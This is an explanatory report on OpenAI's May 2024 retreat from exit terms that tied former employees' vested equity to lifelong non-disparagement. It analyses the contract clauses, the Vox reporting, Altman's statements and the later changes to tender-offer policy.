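# OpenAI's May 2024 Retreat on Non-Disparagement and Equity Clawback Terms

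## How OpenAI's exit papers tied earned equity to silence

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Until May 2024, it told departing employees that they would lose equity they had already earned unless they signed an exit contract, which it called a general release. Those who signed gave up legal claims against OpenAI and promised never to disparage it. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, reported the practice on 17 May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day, and within a week the company said it would release most former employees from the promise. Vox later published several of the underlying documents, which show how the arrangement worked.

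### Vesting, units and tender offers

Technology companies often pay their staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value. The equity vests, or becomes the employee's own, over an agreed period of work. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the contract that governed employee equity, set a standard period of four years. A quarter vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested in equal monthly parts. Someone with a grant of 1,200 units would own 300 after a year and gain 25 a month after that. Employees who leave early normally lose whatever has not yet vested, but employees tend to regard vested equity as theirs, like salary they have already received.

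OpenAI gave employees an unusual form of equity called profit participation units, which were rights to a share of future profits, held through holding companies named Aestas. The first page of the Aestas agreement carries a warning that the company may never make a profit.

The units could still be worth far more than a salary. Business Insider noted that start-up employees often accept lower pay at first in return for equity that may be worth millions if the company succeeds. Many people at OpenAI earned more from units than from base salary, according to a thread by Piper reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024). In October 2025, OpenAI let employees sell up to $30 million of shares each, and roughly 75 of them sold the maximum, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Share Sale Makes Hundreds of Employees Multi-Millionaires*. Technical salaries at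 the company exceeded $500,000 a year, and at $500,000 it would take 60 years to earn $30 million.

OpenAI was private, so holders could not sell their equity on a stock exchange. The company also treats any transfer made without its written consent as void. Holders therefore had to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for them to sell to buyers it has approved. OpenAI had held three such rounds by June 2024, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars* (2024). In at least two of them, former employees could each sell at most $2 million of equity, while current employees could each sell up to $10 million. In December 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from roughly 400 current and former employees, according to Fortune (2024). That is as much as $4 million each on average.

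Technology companies also normally hold their staff to confidentiality, a promise not to reveal company secrets. Non-disparagement is a promise not to make statements that harm the company's reputation. Even a true statement based entirely on public information can break this promise. Piper gave the example of a former employee who tells a friend that OpenAI's latest published research paper is of low quality. That person could be in breach without having revealed a secret.

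### The Aestas agreement

Altman signed the agreement, which is dated 10 April 2023. It governs Aestas, LLC, and its "look-through" clauses apply the same rules to employees who held their units through a sister company, Aestas Management Company.

The threat to cancel equity comes from Section 7.5(c), which gives a departing member 60 days to sign and deliver "a general release of claims" against Aestas and its other members. A member who misses the deadline loses all their units as of the date of departure and must repay any distributions received since then. This affects vested units, since a separate clause already cancels unvested units on departure.

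The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", but it could not take away a departing employee's right to indemnification, to certain overdue distributions, or to claims over events after the departure. The section does not mention non-disparagement.

Employees saw a shorter version of this rule in the unit grant agreement when they joined. The agreement, which Mowshowitz transcribed, repeats the 60-day condition and refers to section 7.5(c). Nobody Piper spoke to at OpenAI had given the line much thought. A "general release" is commonly just a waiver of legal claims, and Piper argued that even a careful reader might have expected to sign only that.

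Section 7.3(b) lets the company remove a member on any of six grounds. If it removes a member on ground 2, 5 or 6, section 7.5(d) lets it cancel all of that member's units at its "sole and absolute discretion". This power is narrower than Vox's summary, which said the company could reduce to zero the vested equity of any employee it terminated. No longer working for OpenAI is ground 1, which 7.5(d) does not cover. Grounds 5 and 6 concern such things as improper admission to membership and members who stand in for more than ten underlying owners, and would seldom apply to an ordinary employee.

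Ground 2 still largely supports Vox's reading. It applies where there is cause for removal, or where the company determines in good faith that a person's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests or those of its affiliates. The second condition does not require misconduct, and the company itself decides whether it is met. OpenAI could have dismissed an employee, judged the person's membership harmful and cancelled the units, backdating the cancellation to the conduct it objected to. The grant agreement, as Mowshowitz transcribed it, is narrower, with units going to zero only when the company removes someone for an act or omission that amounts to cause. It is unclear which wording would have prevailed in a dispute.

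Even a member who signed everything became an "assignee" on leaving, who still shares in profits but has no vote and almost no right to information. Section 7.8(g) allows the company to buy out an assignee at any time, at its sole discretion, for cash equal to fair market value. A forced sale at a fair price is less drastic than cancellation, but it ends any further gain. Former employees doubted that the price would be fair. They told CNBC that each time they received units, they had to send the US tax authority a document giving the fair market value of the grant as $0. A right to future profits can be worth nothing when granted and a great deal later, so the filing did not by itself set the buyout price. OpenAI responded that it had never required a repurchase at $0.

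Section 7.9 covers tender offers. The manager, OpenAI GP, decides the timing and price of a sale, how many units holders may sell, and which holders may take part. Vested units "may be eligible", but the section gives their holders no right to take part.

### The separation letter and general release

OpenAI's (2024) exit papers began with a separation letter, in which the company confirmed the employee's resignation, ended vesting on the last day of work, and told anyone with vested units to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units".

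The general release has 25 paragraphs. Under paragraph 1, employees who sign keep the equity they had already earned, meaning all units that had vested by their date of departure. They receive no severance pay, additional equity or anything else for signing.

Much of the text after that is a conventional waiver of claims, including discrimination, wrongful termination and retaliation. Under paragraph 5, the employee may give information to government agencies but may not collect money from claims the agencies pursue. In paragraph 9, the employee declares that he or she signed without duress and either had a lawyer or chose not to have one.

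Paragraph 10 requires the employee to keep the contract's terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. The employee is liable if any of them reveals the terms. The paragraph makes exceptions for disclosures that the law requires, for rights under US labour law and for information about sexual harassment or abuse. In the online discussion *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee described staying quiet about the release after OpenAI lifted the non-disparagement clause, because the duty not to acknowledge the clause still seemed to apply. OpenAI's HR department gave permission to discuss it when asked.

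Paragraph 12 requires the employee to keep trade secrets, data, forecasts and similar material confidential. In the separate non-disparagement clause, paragraph 14, the employee agrees not to communicate "any disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI to any third party, "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause has no exception for true statements and no end date. It also covers statements about OpenAI's officers, directors, employees, equity holders and affiliates, so criticism of an individual executive could breach it. OpenAI makes no matching promise about the employee.

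The phrase "reasonably calculated to harm" would probably exclude an offhand remark to a friend, which puts Piper's research-paper example at the outer edge of the clause. Paragraph 14 also exempts rights protected by labour law, such as employees' right to act together over their working conditions, and compliance with the law or with valid orders from courts and government agencies. None of these exceptions would clearly have covered a former researcher's article arguing that OpenAI neglected safety.

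Under paragraph 11, if OpenAI establishes a breach, it may recover its legal fees and whatever the employee received under the contract, including equity. It may also seek damages and an injunction. The vested units are the only thing the employee receives under paragraph 1, so OpenAI could try to take them back, and this risk has no time limit.

Under paragraph 24, the release is void unless the employee signs it within seven days, but the separation letter and the Aestas agreement both allow 60 days.

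### An invented example

A hypothetical employee, Dana, has 1,000 vested units worth $1,000 each, or $1 million in all. The papers arrive on Dana's last day, 1 March. The seven days for signing the general release end on 8 March, and the 60 days for delivering a release end on 30 April.

| What Dana does | What the papers provided |
|---|---|
| Signs by 8 March | Dana keeps all 1,000 units but needs a tender offer to sell them, and may never disparage OpenAI. |
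| Refuses | The offered release lapses on 8 March. If Dana has delivered no acceptable release by 30 April, the units fall to zero with effect from 1 March, a loss of $1 million. |
| Signs, then criticises OpenAI in public years later | If OpenAI establishes a breach, it may take back the units and recover its legal fees. |

Between 8 March and 30 April, Dana could still ask for a new copy or send a plain waiver of claims drafted by a lawyer. OpenAI could reject the lawyer's version because the release had to be acceptable to the company. The table shows what the papers permitted, but OpenAI has said that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity.

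### How OpenAI applied the terms

Vox reviewed two cases in which the termination papers expired after seven days. In the spring of 2024, one employee asked for another week to go through them, and an OpenAI representative replied that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". Another employee asked for two more weeks and was told that failing to sign "could impact your equity", that this was true for everyone, and that "we're just doing things by the book".

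This defence is only partly right. The papers did put every leaver's vested equity at risk, so the warning described them accurately. But OpenAI had written the papers itself, and they gave leavers 60 days to sign. Missing the seven-day deadline voided one copy of the contract but did not cancel any units. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fallout* (2024), OpenAI always extended the deadline when a leaver challenged it, which suggests that the company did not treat it as fixed either. Mowshowitz also spoke to someone who drafts such agreements professionally and had got in touch to defend OpenAI. This person thought that employees who receive equity should expect a non-disparagement clause, but called a seven-day limit highly unusual and did not think it fair to stretch a "release of claims" into a lifelong ban on criticism.

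Vox found that most departing employees gave in and signed. After one declined and sought legal advice, OpenAI sent him new papers. It no longer threatened to cancel his units, but wrote that unless he signed the general release, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or any other sale the company arranged. CNBC saw the same wording in an exit agreement, which also required sellers to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI".

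If excluded, Dana would still have owned 1,000 units but would have had no permitted way to sell them. Exclusion also had a firmer contractual basis than cancellation, because section 7.9 already let the manager choose who could sell. As Piper pointed out, it also let OpenAI say truthfully that it had never clawed back vested equity.

When Vox asked whether OpenAI had used this tactic or planned to, a spokesperson said that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked, but did not address what they had signed. In June a spokesperson told CNBC that "all eligible" current and former employees had been offered the chance to sell, whatever they signed at departure. Neither outlet reported a case in which OpenAI shut someone out of a sale for refusing the release.

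### Whether the terms were enforceable

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to claw back vested equity is "egregious and unusual". Her comment is about normal practice, and an unusual term can still be binding. Piper thought the arrangement might not hold up in court. Published legal analysis does not go much further. Paragraph 20 of the release requires disputes to be arbitrated in San Francisco under California law, so a decision might never become public.

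Much would have depended on what "general release" meant. Employees had agreed in advance to sign one, and OpenAI could point out that section 7.5(c) let the company decide its form and substance, subject to a few listed limits that do not concern speech. A departing employee could reply that a release of claims is a familiar kind of document and does not include a lifelong ban on criticism. OpenAI's reading would have let the company put almost any demand into the exit papers, so employees would have kept their vested pay only as long as OpenAI chose. The parties also differed, since section 7.5(c) calls for a release in favour of Aestas and its members, whereas the contract that departing employees received was with their employer, OpenAI OpCo, and covered their whole employment.

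A departing employee could also have challenged paragraph 1. Under contract law, each side must generally give something in return for the other's promise, and the employee already had the units. OpenAI would probably have answered that the units had depended on a release from the day of the grant, so letting the employee keep them was worth something. That answer is stronger for the waiver of claims than for the non-disparagement clause, because the grant agreement mentions the waiver but not non-disparagement.

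Labour law offered another way to challenge the terms. In *McLaren Macomb* (February 2023), the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects employees' right to act together, ruled against certain broadly worded confidentiality and non-disparagement terms in separation agreements. O'Melveny's *NLRB Tackles Separation Agreements* (2023) explains that under the ruling an employer breaks the law merely by offering such terms, whether or not the employee belongs to a union. The ruling protects only non-supervisory employees, so it may not have helped the more senior people leaving OpenAI. OpenAI had also written exceptions for labour-law rights into paragraphs 10 and 14, and could have argued that these were enough.

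In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, one former employee who signed the release reported later legal advice that the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, especially if the non-disparagement clause was read strictly. The lawyer's reasoning is not public.

Lawyers were more divided over OpenAI's control of sales. Doug Brayley, a partner at the law firm Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that the company seemed to be playing hardball but was far from alone, since private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over how they buy back equity. Two lawyers who spoke anonymously were more critical of OpenAI for barring former employees who had joined competitors from its official tender offers. One saw a plausible argument for a lawsuit based on the rules against non-compete agreements, and the other called the practice "undue pressure".

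A departing employee with a good legal argument still faced risk. Someone who refused to sign had to wait out the 60 days to learn whether OpenAI would cancel the units. Someone who signed and later spoke out faced arbitration in which, under paragraph 20, the loser generally pays the winner's legal fees. Even a win might have been partial, because under paragraph 18 the rest of the contract, including the waiver of claims, would stay in force if a court found the non-disparagement clause invalid.

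## The first report, Altman's apology and the leaked documents

OpenAI's exit terms became public at the end of the week of 13 May 2024. That Monday, the company had launched GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned within days of the launch. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist, and the two men led the superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in 2023 to work out how people could keep control of AI far more intelligent than themselves.

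Sutskever had also taken part in the board's attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. The directors announced that Altman "was not consistently candid" with them but gave no details. They had to take him back within days. Sutskever later expressed regret publicly and supported Altman's return.

Sutskever left with a friendly message predicting that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned." On the morning of Friday 17 May, he added that he feared the company had moved away from a safety-focused culture. Outsiders had spent the week guessing why the two had left, and the former employees who might have known more were not talking.

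### The first Vox story

Later that Friday, the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) offered an explanation for the silence. Piper had seen the exit agreement and reported that departing employees who refused its lifelong ban on criticism, or later broke it, could lose their vested equity.

This explains why former employees in general stayed silent better than it explains how Sutskever and Leike behaved. Piper did not report whether either man had signed, and Leike had already criticised the company that morning.

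OpenAI did not comment in time for publication. Afterwards, a spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled a current or former employee's vested equity, and would not do so if departing employees declined to sign a release or non-disparagement agreement. Sources close to the company told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. Asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

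That answer did not account for OpenAI's separation letter, which required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units. Either the company had been making a threat it did not mean, or it had changed its position. The spokesperson did not say which, and did not mention that anyone was revising the papers.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Piper's story named one former employee who had refused to sign, the safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. He had written publicly that he left because he no longer trusted the company to "behave responsibly around the time of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is OpenAI's term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, which the company says it aims to build. Someone who left for that reason might well want to criticise OpenAI later, and the release would have forbidden that for life.

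Kokotajlo believed that refusing to sign would cost him his vested equity. Piper gave no figure but wrote that Kokotajlo had to surrender what would probably have become a huge sum of money. Because he had not signed the release, its secrecy paragraph did not bind him, and he could confirm under his own name the choice he had faced. People who had signed risked losing their units if they did the same.

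Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher who left in about the spring of 2023, did sign. In a post of 24 May 2024, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, he wrote that he had signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". His post is direct evidence that the threat of losing equity led at least one person to sign, whether or not OpenAI would have carried it out.

Kokotajlo seems to have kept his units, although early reports treated them as already lost. Fortune wrote that he had voluntarily sacrificed his share and that Altman later confirmed the claims. Altman confirmed only that the provision existed, and he denied that anyone had lost equity under it. On 22 May, OpenAI told Vox that it had not taken away vested equity "even when people didn't sign the departure documents". Kokotajlo had not signed, so by the company's account he kept his units, though he had expected to lose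 them when he made his decision.

### Altman's post and Kwon's message

Altman replied on X on the afternoon of Saturday 18 May, a little more than a day after the story appeared. He repeated that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He acknowledged "a provision about potential equity cancellation in our previous exit docs", which he said should never have been in any document or communication. He said this was one of the few times he had been genuinely embarrassed running OpenAI, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

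He also wrote that a team had been fixing the standard exit paperwork for the past month or so. He said that former employees who were worried about an old agreement they had signed could contact him, and the company would fix that too. This left it to them to approach the chief executive of the company they had promised not to criticise.

The news caused an uproar inside OpenAI, according to Piper's sources, and other executives apologised to staff. In a message leaked to Vox, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019. He said the team "did catch this ~month ago", and he took the blame for their not catching it sooner.

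Kwon's message supports Altman's timetable but makes the problem look larger. If the provision dated from 2019, it had applied for about five years. Kwon had been OpenAI's general counsel as recently as 2023. The word "catch" also implies that the provision was a drafting error nobody had noticed, which does not fit well with the documents Piper published next.

### The second story and the signatures

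Piper's second story appeared in Vox on Wednesday 22 May and drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Piper had been reading the Aestas agreement because OpenAI had cited it to a departing employee as the source of its authority. One Sunday night, presumably 19 May, the day after Altman's post, Piper checked the signature page to see who had set up the arrangement and found three signatures, all Altman's.

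The exit papers carried the names of other executives. Three documents did separate parts of the work:

| Document | Who signed for the company | Threat to vested units | Link to non-disparagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement, 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, chief executive | Units fall to zero if the leaver does not deliver a general release within 60 days | None in the text |
| Separation letter | Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | Leaver must sign a release within 60 days to keep vested units | Indirect: the release that came with it contained the clause |
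| General release | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | OpenAI may recover the units if it establishes a breach | Direct: the leaver keeps the units and promises not to disparage OpenAI |

Piper asked OpenAI whether the clauses had got into the Aestas agreement without Altman's knowledge, and if so how. Kwon apologized for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us" and said the company was working to fix the problem as quickly as possible, but he did not answer the question. OpenAI also did not answer when Piper asked whether Altman's public statements contradicted the documents he had signed.

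In a fuller statement to Vox that evening, the company apologised again and announced changes to its exit terms. Vox added three versions of the exit documents to the story the next day.

### How Altman's other claims compare with the papers

Altman's statement that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity has held up best. Neither Vox story contains a case of cancelled units, and Piper accepted that the statement was technically true. But the absence of cancellations may show only that most leavers signed, since a threat of this kind works as long as people believe it. The statement also left out OpenAI's other threat, which was to exclude a man from future tender offers after he had declined to sign.

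Altman's promise about the future was less complete than "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" made it sound. He specifically committed to protecting people who did not sign, but he did not separately address people who had signed and later criticised the company, whose units were at risk under paragraph 11 of the release. The hypothetical Dana could take comfort from the post when refusing to sign, but after signing and publishing a critical article years later, Dana would have had to rely on the words "full stop". The post on X also did not amend the Aestas agreement. Former employees told Piper they were nervous because the agreement gave OpenAI several ways to retaliate, and the company could give up one and keep the others.

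The phrase "previous exit docs" was misleading. OpenAI had still been using the documents that spring, and Altman wrote in his post that their replacement was unfinished. The provision was also in the Aestas agreement and the grant agreement, so rewriting the separation letter would have removed the warning that departing employees saw but not the power to cancel their equity.

The claim that a fix was already under way has some support, because Kwon gave staff the same date, about a month earlier. But his message is not independent confirmation, since he was one of the executives responsible and wrote it after the story broke. It is odd that the spokesperson did not mention the revision on 17 May, when Piper asked directly whether the policy had changed. The spokesperson may not have known about it, or it may have been at an early stage.

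Even if the team did begin work in April, Kwon's account means people at OpenAI knew about the provision for around a month before Vox reported it. The company did not apologise to former employees or offer to release those who had signed until after the report.

### Whether Altman knew

When Altman wrote "I did not know this was happening", he might have meant that he did not know the provision existed, or that he did not know staff were using it to make leavers sign a non-disparagement clause. Vox took him to mean the former, and the rest of the post favours that reading, since the sentence before it is about a provision in the company's documents. The distinction matters because his signature is much stronger evidence that he knew the provision existed than that he knew how staff were using it.

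Altman could plausibly have signed the 2023 Aestas agreement without knowing about the provision. Chief executives sign many long agreements prepared by lawyers, and often rely on a summary. The contract was "amended and restated", meaning a new version of an older one, and Kwon dated the provision to 2019, so the lawyers may have carried it over without drawing attention to it. Altman's three signatures on one page look like a formality, with one officer signing in several roles, and do not suggest close reading. The agreement also does not mention non-disparagement, and Altman did not sign the release that contained the non-disparagement clause, so he could have read the whole agreement without learning that OpenAI was making people choose between their equity and their freedom to criticise it.

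But this defence fails if the denial is read more broadly. Section 7.5(c) plainly allows OpenAI to cancel vested units, and it is among the rules for what was, for many employees, the larger part of their pay. Altman either read those rules and knew that OpenAI could cancel vested equity, or signed them without learning what they contained. His post is consistent only with the second possibility, and he partly conceded this failure when he wrote that he should have known.

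Gizmodo reported at the time that the documents "suggest Altman did know". Altman's signature makes him responsible for the agreement and makes it less likely that he was unaware of the clause, but it does not prove what he read or what he remembered a year later. Piper was more careful, writing that it was hard to understand how the executives could have signed such papers without realising what was happening. She did not report an email, memo or meeting in which anyone explained the clause to Altman.

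The case against Kwon and Lightcap is stronger because OpenAI gave departing employees the documents that bore their names. The threat to vested units was one of the main points of Kwon's separation letter, and Lightcap's release set out the exchange of equity for silence. Their signatures do not prove that they knew the terms, since a company can send a standard letter many times without the executive who signed it rereading it. But someone at OpenAI did understand them. When a departing employee challenged the threat to his equity, the company threatened instead to block him from selling it, citing the Aestas agreement. That took a deliberate reading of the contract, which is hard to reconcile with an unnoticed drafting error. Piper could not establish who had authorised the new threat.

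OpenAI's failure to answer Vox's questions counts only modestly against Altman. If he had relied on a lawyer's summary that left out the clause when he signed, the company could easily have said so. But companies facing possible lawsuits often refuse to discuss who knew what, even when the answer would help them.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

According to a published summary of the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025), OpenAI first tried to deal with several crises in one staff meeting, including the equity terms, the complaints about safety, and an accusation by the actress Scarlett Johansson that one of ChatGPT's voices imitated hers. Further reporting then suggested that executives had known more about the equity documents than they first admitted. At a later meeting, Altman conceded that the problem was broader and older than the leadership had first claimed.

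This admission concerns the terms themselves, which Kwon had already told staff went back to 2019, and is not a statement by Altman that he had known about them. It means that the leadership's first account to employees was wrong on points other than Altman's knowledge, which weakens the rest of that account. Some employees began to wonder whether the directors who fired Altman in November 2023 had been right about his candour.

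Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most direct accusation in April 2025, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, another co-founder, who accused OpenAI and Altman of betraying the company's nonprofit mission. Twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo and Hilton, asked the court for permission to file a brief. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Markov attached a declaration calling Altman "a person of low integrity". Markov stated that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the non-disparagement agreements and how involved he was in them. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegation.

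Markov told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot of money if Musk won. This financial interest conflicted with any motive that his earlier move to Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, might suggest.

Markov's declaration nevertheless adds little evidence about what Altman knew. In the passage that The Decoder quoted, Markov wrote that "this course of events led me to believe" that Altman had lied, referring to Altman's denial and the later appearance of documents with Altman's signature. Markov based this conclusion on facts that had been public since May 2024, though he was also among the employees Altman had addressed. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, did not decide whether Markov was right. She refused the request to file the brief because it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues then before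 the court.

Musk's case went to trial in 2026, and Altman's honesty became one of its themes. Altman testified on 12 May that he was honest and trustworthy (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, Associated Press). In cross-examination, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo cited a former board member's testimony about a "toxic culture of lying" and seven former OpenAI officials who had said that Altman was not trustworthy, according to the German broadcaster DW. This testimony may affect how much weight a reader gives to Altman's word, but it cannot establish what he had read when he signed the Aestas agreement in April 2023.

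## What OpenAI gave up and what it kept

Altman's post of 18 May 2024 left it to former employees to contact him if an old agreement worried them. Over the next five days, OpenAI replaced that offer with a general release. Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the exit terms at the weekly staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The same day, OpenAI told Vox that it was "identifying and reaching out to" former employees who had signed a standard exit agreement, to release them from non-disparagement and confirm that their vested equity was safe.

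In a fuller statement that evening, OpenAI said it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and releasing former employees from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Piper called this a huge step forward from the first apology. The release covered former employees whether or not they had asked for help, and OpenAI promised to contact them. The hypothetical Dana, who signed and kept 1,000 units, could now publish a critical article with much less fear of losing them.

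### The memo of 23 May

OpenAI wrote to former employees on Thursday 23 May and told current staff about the change. The company wrote that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not the recipient had signed, according to the copy reviewed for Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). CNBC also saw the memo and quoted its account of the old practice, that recipients "may have been informed" that they had to sign a release to keep their units. This wording understated the demand in a separation letter, which said they were required to sign.

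OpenAI also gave up its non-solicitation terms. Such terms usually stop former employees from recruiting old colleagues or luring away customers. The closest match in the exit papers seems to be the opening of paragraph 14, which barred interference with OpenAI's relationships with its employees, suppliers and investors, among others. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* treated this as a ban on anything that might damage the company's finances. Hilton replied that it was meant only to stop people from stealing business relationships. Under the broader reading, even a neutrally worded critical safety assessment might have breached the contract if it put off an investor.

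The wording of the emails varied. OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which on its face covers the whole agreement. Someone who had worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was a nonprofit and gave no equity, was released only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation provisions. Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also reported being released from only those two provisions.

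Barnes doubted the email's legal status because paragraph 19 of OpenAI's general release said that only a writing signed by both sides could change the contract. But the same paragraph mentions waivers, and a company can usually give up its own rights without the other side's signature. A former employee who criticised OpenAI in reliance on the email would have had a good defence. Still, "does not intend to enforce" is weaker than releasing former employees from the terms, since OpenAI could later say that its intentions had changed. Barnes thought that suing someone over reasonable safety criticism would be against OpenAI's own interests anyway.

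### The exception for mutual agreements

Under a mutual non-disparagement agreement, OpenAI and the employee each promise not to disparage the other. OpenAI made no such promise in its standard general release, so the exception did not apply to anyone who had signed the release unaltered. A departing employee would normally have had to negotiate for a mutual agreement.

OpenAI did not publish a list of the former employees with mutual non-disparagement agreements or explain why it kept those agreements in force. It could have released them from their promises while keeping its own, but then they could have disparaged OpenAI while it remained barred from disparaging them. Ending both promises would have required each former employee's consent, and some may have valued OpenAI's promise not to disparage them.

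Bloomberg wrote that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees. It gave no figures and did not explain why it wrote "a majority" instead of "all", but the most likely reason is the exception for mutual agreements mentioned in the same article. "A majority" could mean little more than half, but the true share was probably much higher. In the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Hilton guessed that the exception covered only the people who had left to found Anthropic and perhaps a handful of other senior figures. Piper wrote that it included Sutskever and probably Anthropic's leaders.

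If they were right, few people remained bound, but those few had been unusually close to OpenAI's decisions.

### Whether everyone received the memo

A week after the memo, *Canaries* had counted more than 500 former employees who might have signed, and only five who had publicly reported a release. It said OpenAI had probably not written to everyone. Its list included people working on AI policy or safety testing, some at government institutes in the United States and Britain, and it argued that nobody could credibly assess OpenAI while under a duty not to criticise it.

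Silence was hard to interpret because people still bound by the clause could not say so. The post therefore invited anyone free of it to announce that, so that silence from the others would be stronger evidence that they were still bound. The idea came from "warrant canaries", notices in which companies state that they have never received a secret government order for customer data, and which they can take down if one arrives.

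The figure of 500 was a count of former staff, some of whom had never signed. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute and Chris Painter of METR were among those who said so, and the authors corrected the post.

Piper gave the best evidence that the release was real. She replied that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the memo had since told her they were free, and many others had confirmed this. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from those with mutual agreements. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably receive it, but OpenAI's HR department reliably released them if they asked, which in practice was close to what Altman had first offered.

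Piper's contacts were not a random sample, since people willing to talk to a journalist may differ from those who are not. But they shared no obvious trait that would have let OpenAI release them and quietly leave out the rest. Hilton, who had received the release himself, attributed the lack of announcements to the fact that most people do not want to attach their names to a controversy and many never wanted to disparage their former employer.

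### What stayed in force

Former employees still could not reveal company secrets after the release. Besides the confidentiality duty in the exit papers, they had signed a separate confidentiality agreement when they joined, and OpenAI's general release left that agreement fully in force. Barnes considered confidentiality a bigger obstacle to safety criticism than non-disparagement, because it covers whatever an employee saw inside the company. Ending the non-disparagement clause mainly helps people whose criticism rests on public information. Barnes also pointed to informal pressure, such as a laboratory becoming less willing to collaborate on research or making life harder for a critic's former colleagues.

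The waiver of legal claims also remained in force, at least for those whose emails lifted only two provisions. Paragraph 6 lists retaliation and "whistleblowing (under federal or state law)" among the claims an employee gives up, as far as the law permits. Someone who signed the release after, in their view, being punished by OpenAI for raising a safety concern could now say so in public if they revealed no secrets, but might still be unable to sue. In its statement of 22 May, OpenAI did not say it would stop asking departing employees for such a waiver.

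OpenAI kept its power to decide who could sell equity and when. The clauses in the Aestas agreement that allowed it to cancel units also remained, although the company had now promised not to use them.

### Access to tender offers

A promise not to cancel units is worth less if the holder can never sell them. OpenAI had told Vox that former employees had historically been eligible to sell at the same price as everyone else. Piper asked the company to go further and commit to not excluding anyone from a sale for refusing to sign a document or for criticising it.

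The assurance about price did not cover how much each person could sell, and former employees had faced a much lower limit. In late May, one former employee emailed OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude people from tender offers "under any circumstances" and whether it would force anyone to sell. He had received no answer when CNBC reported on the matter on 11 June. OpenAI said it was responding to individual inquiries.

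In an internal document, OpenAI gave practical reasons for treating sellers differently. It handled former employees separately to avoid delays for current staff. People at competing companies sold through direct deals because the law required OpenAI to give certain information to everyone in the same tender offer. In earlier rounds, that information had included detailed financial data and unannounced terms of OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft. OpenAI had an obvious interest in keeping it from a competitor's staff, but the arrangement also made leaving for a competitor more costly.

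OpenAI changed the rules in the second half of June, according to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024):

| Matter | Earlier practice | Policy of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales limit | In at least two rounds, $2 million for former employees and $10 million for current ones | The same limit for both |
| Order of sale | Former employees typically sold months after current ones | Current employees have priority if holders offer more than investors will buy |
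| Former employees at competitors | Direct deals outside the official tender offer | The same treatment as other former employees |
| Forced buyout at fair market value | Allowed at any time, at the company's discretion | OpenAI "will not enforce" the provision and will revise its documents |

These substantial concessions removed two of the main ways OpenAI could have put financial pressure on a critic. But applying the same limit to all sellers does not determine who is allowed to sell. CNBC's account of the policy contains no promise of the kind Piper had requested, and OpenAI could presumably change an internal policy again.

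The SoftBank purchase of December 2024 was an early test. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, cited a source with knowledge of the sale who said each participant could sell up to $10 million of vested stock. Former employees, previously capped at $2 million, were sure of being able to sell at least that much. Eligible holders had about $2 billion of stock, and SoftBank would buy $1.6 billion. If everyone had tried to sell, former employees would have borne the $400 million shortfall because current staff had priority.

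Goldman also noted that three of Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, seemed to meet the criteria, which suggests that OpenAI had stopped shutting out competitors. Anthropic would not say whether any of its people took part. In August 2025, Fortune (2025) reported talks over a sale of about $6 billion of shares to investors including Thrive Capital and SoftBank, with former employees again among the planned sellers.

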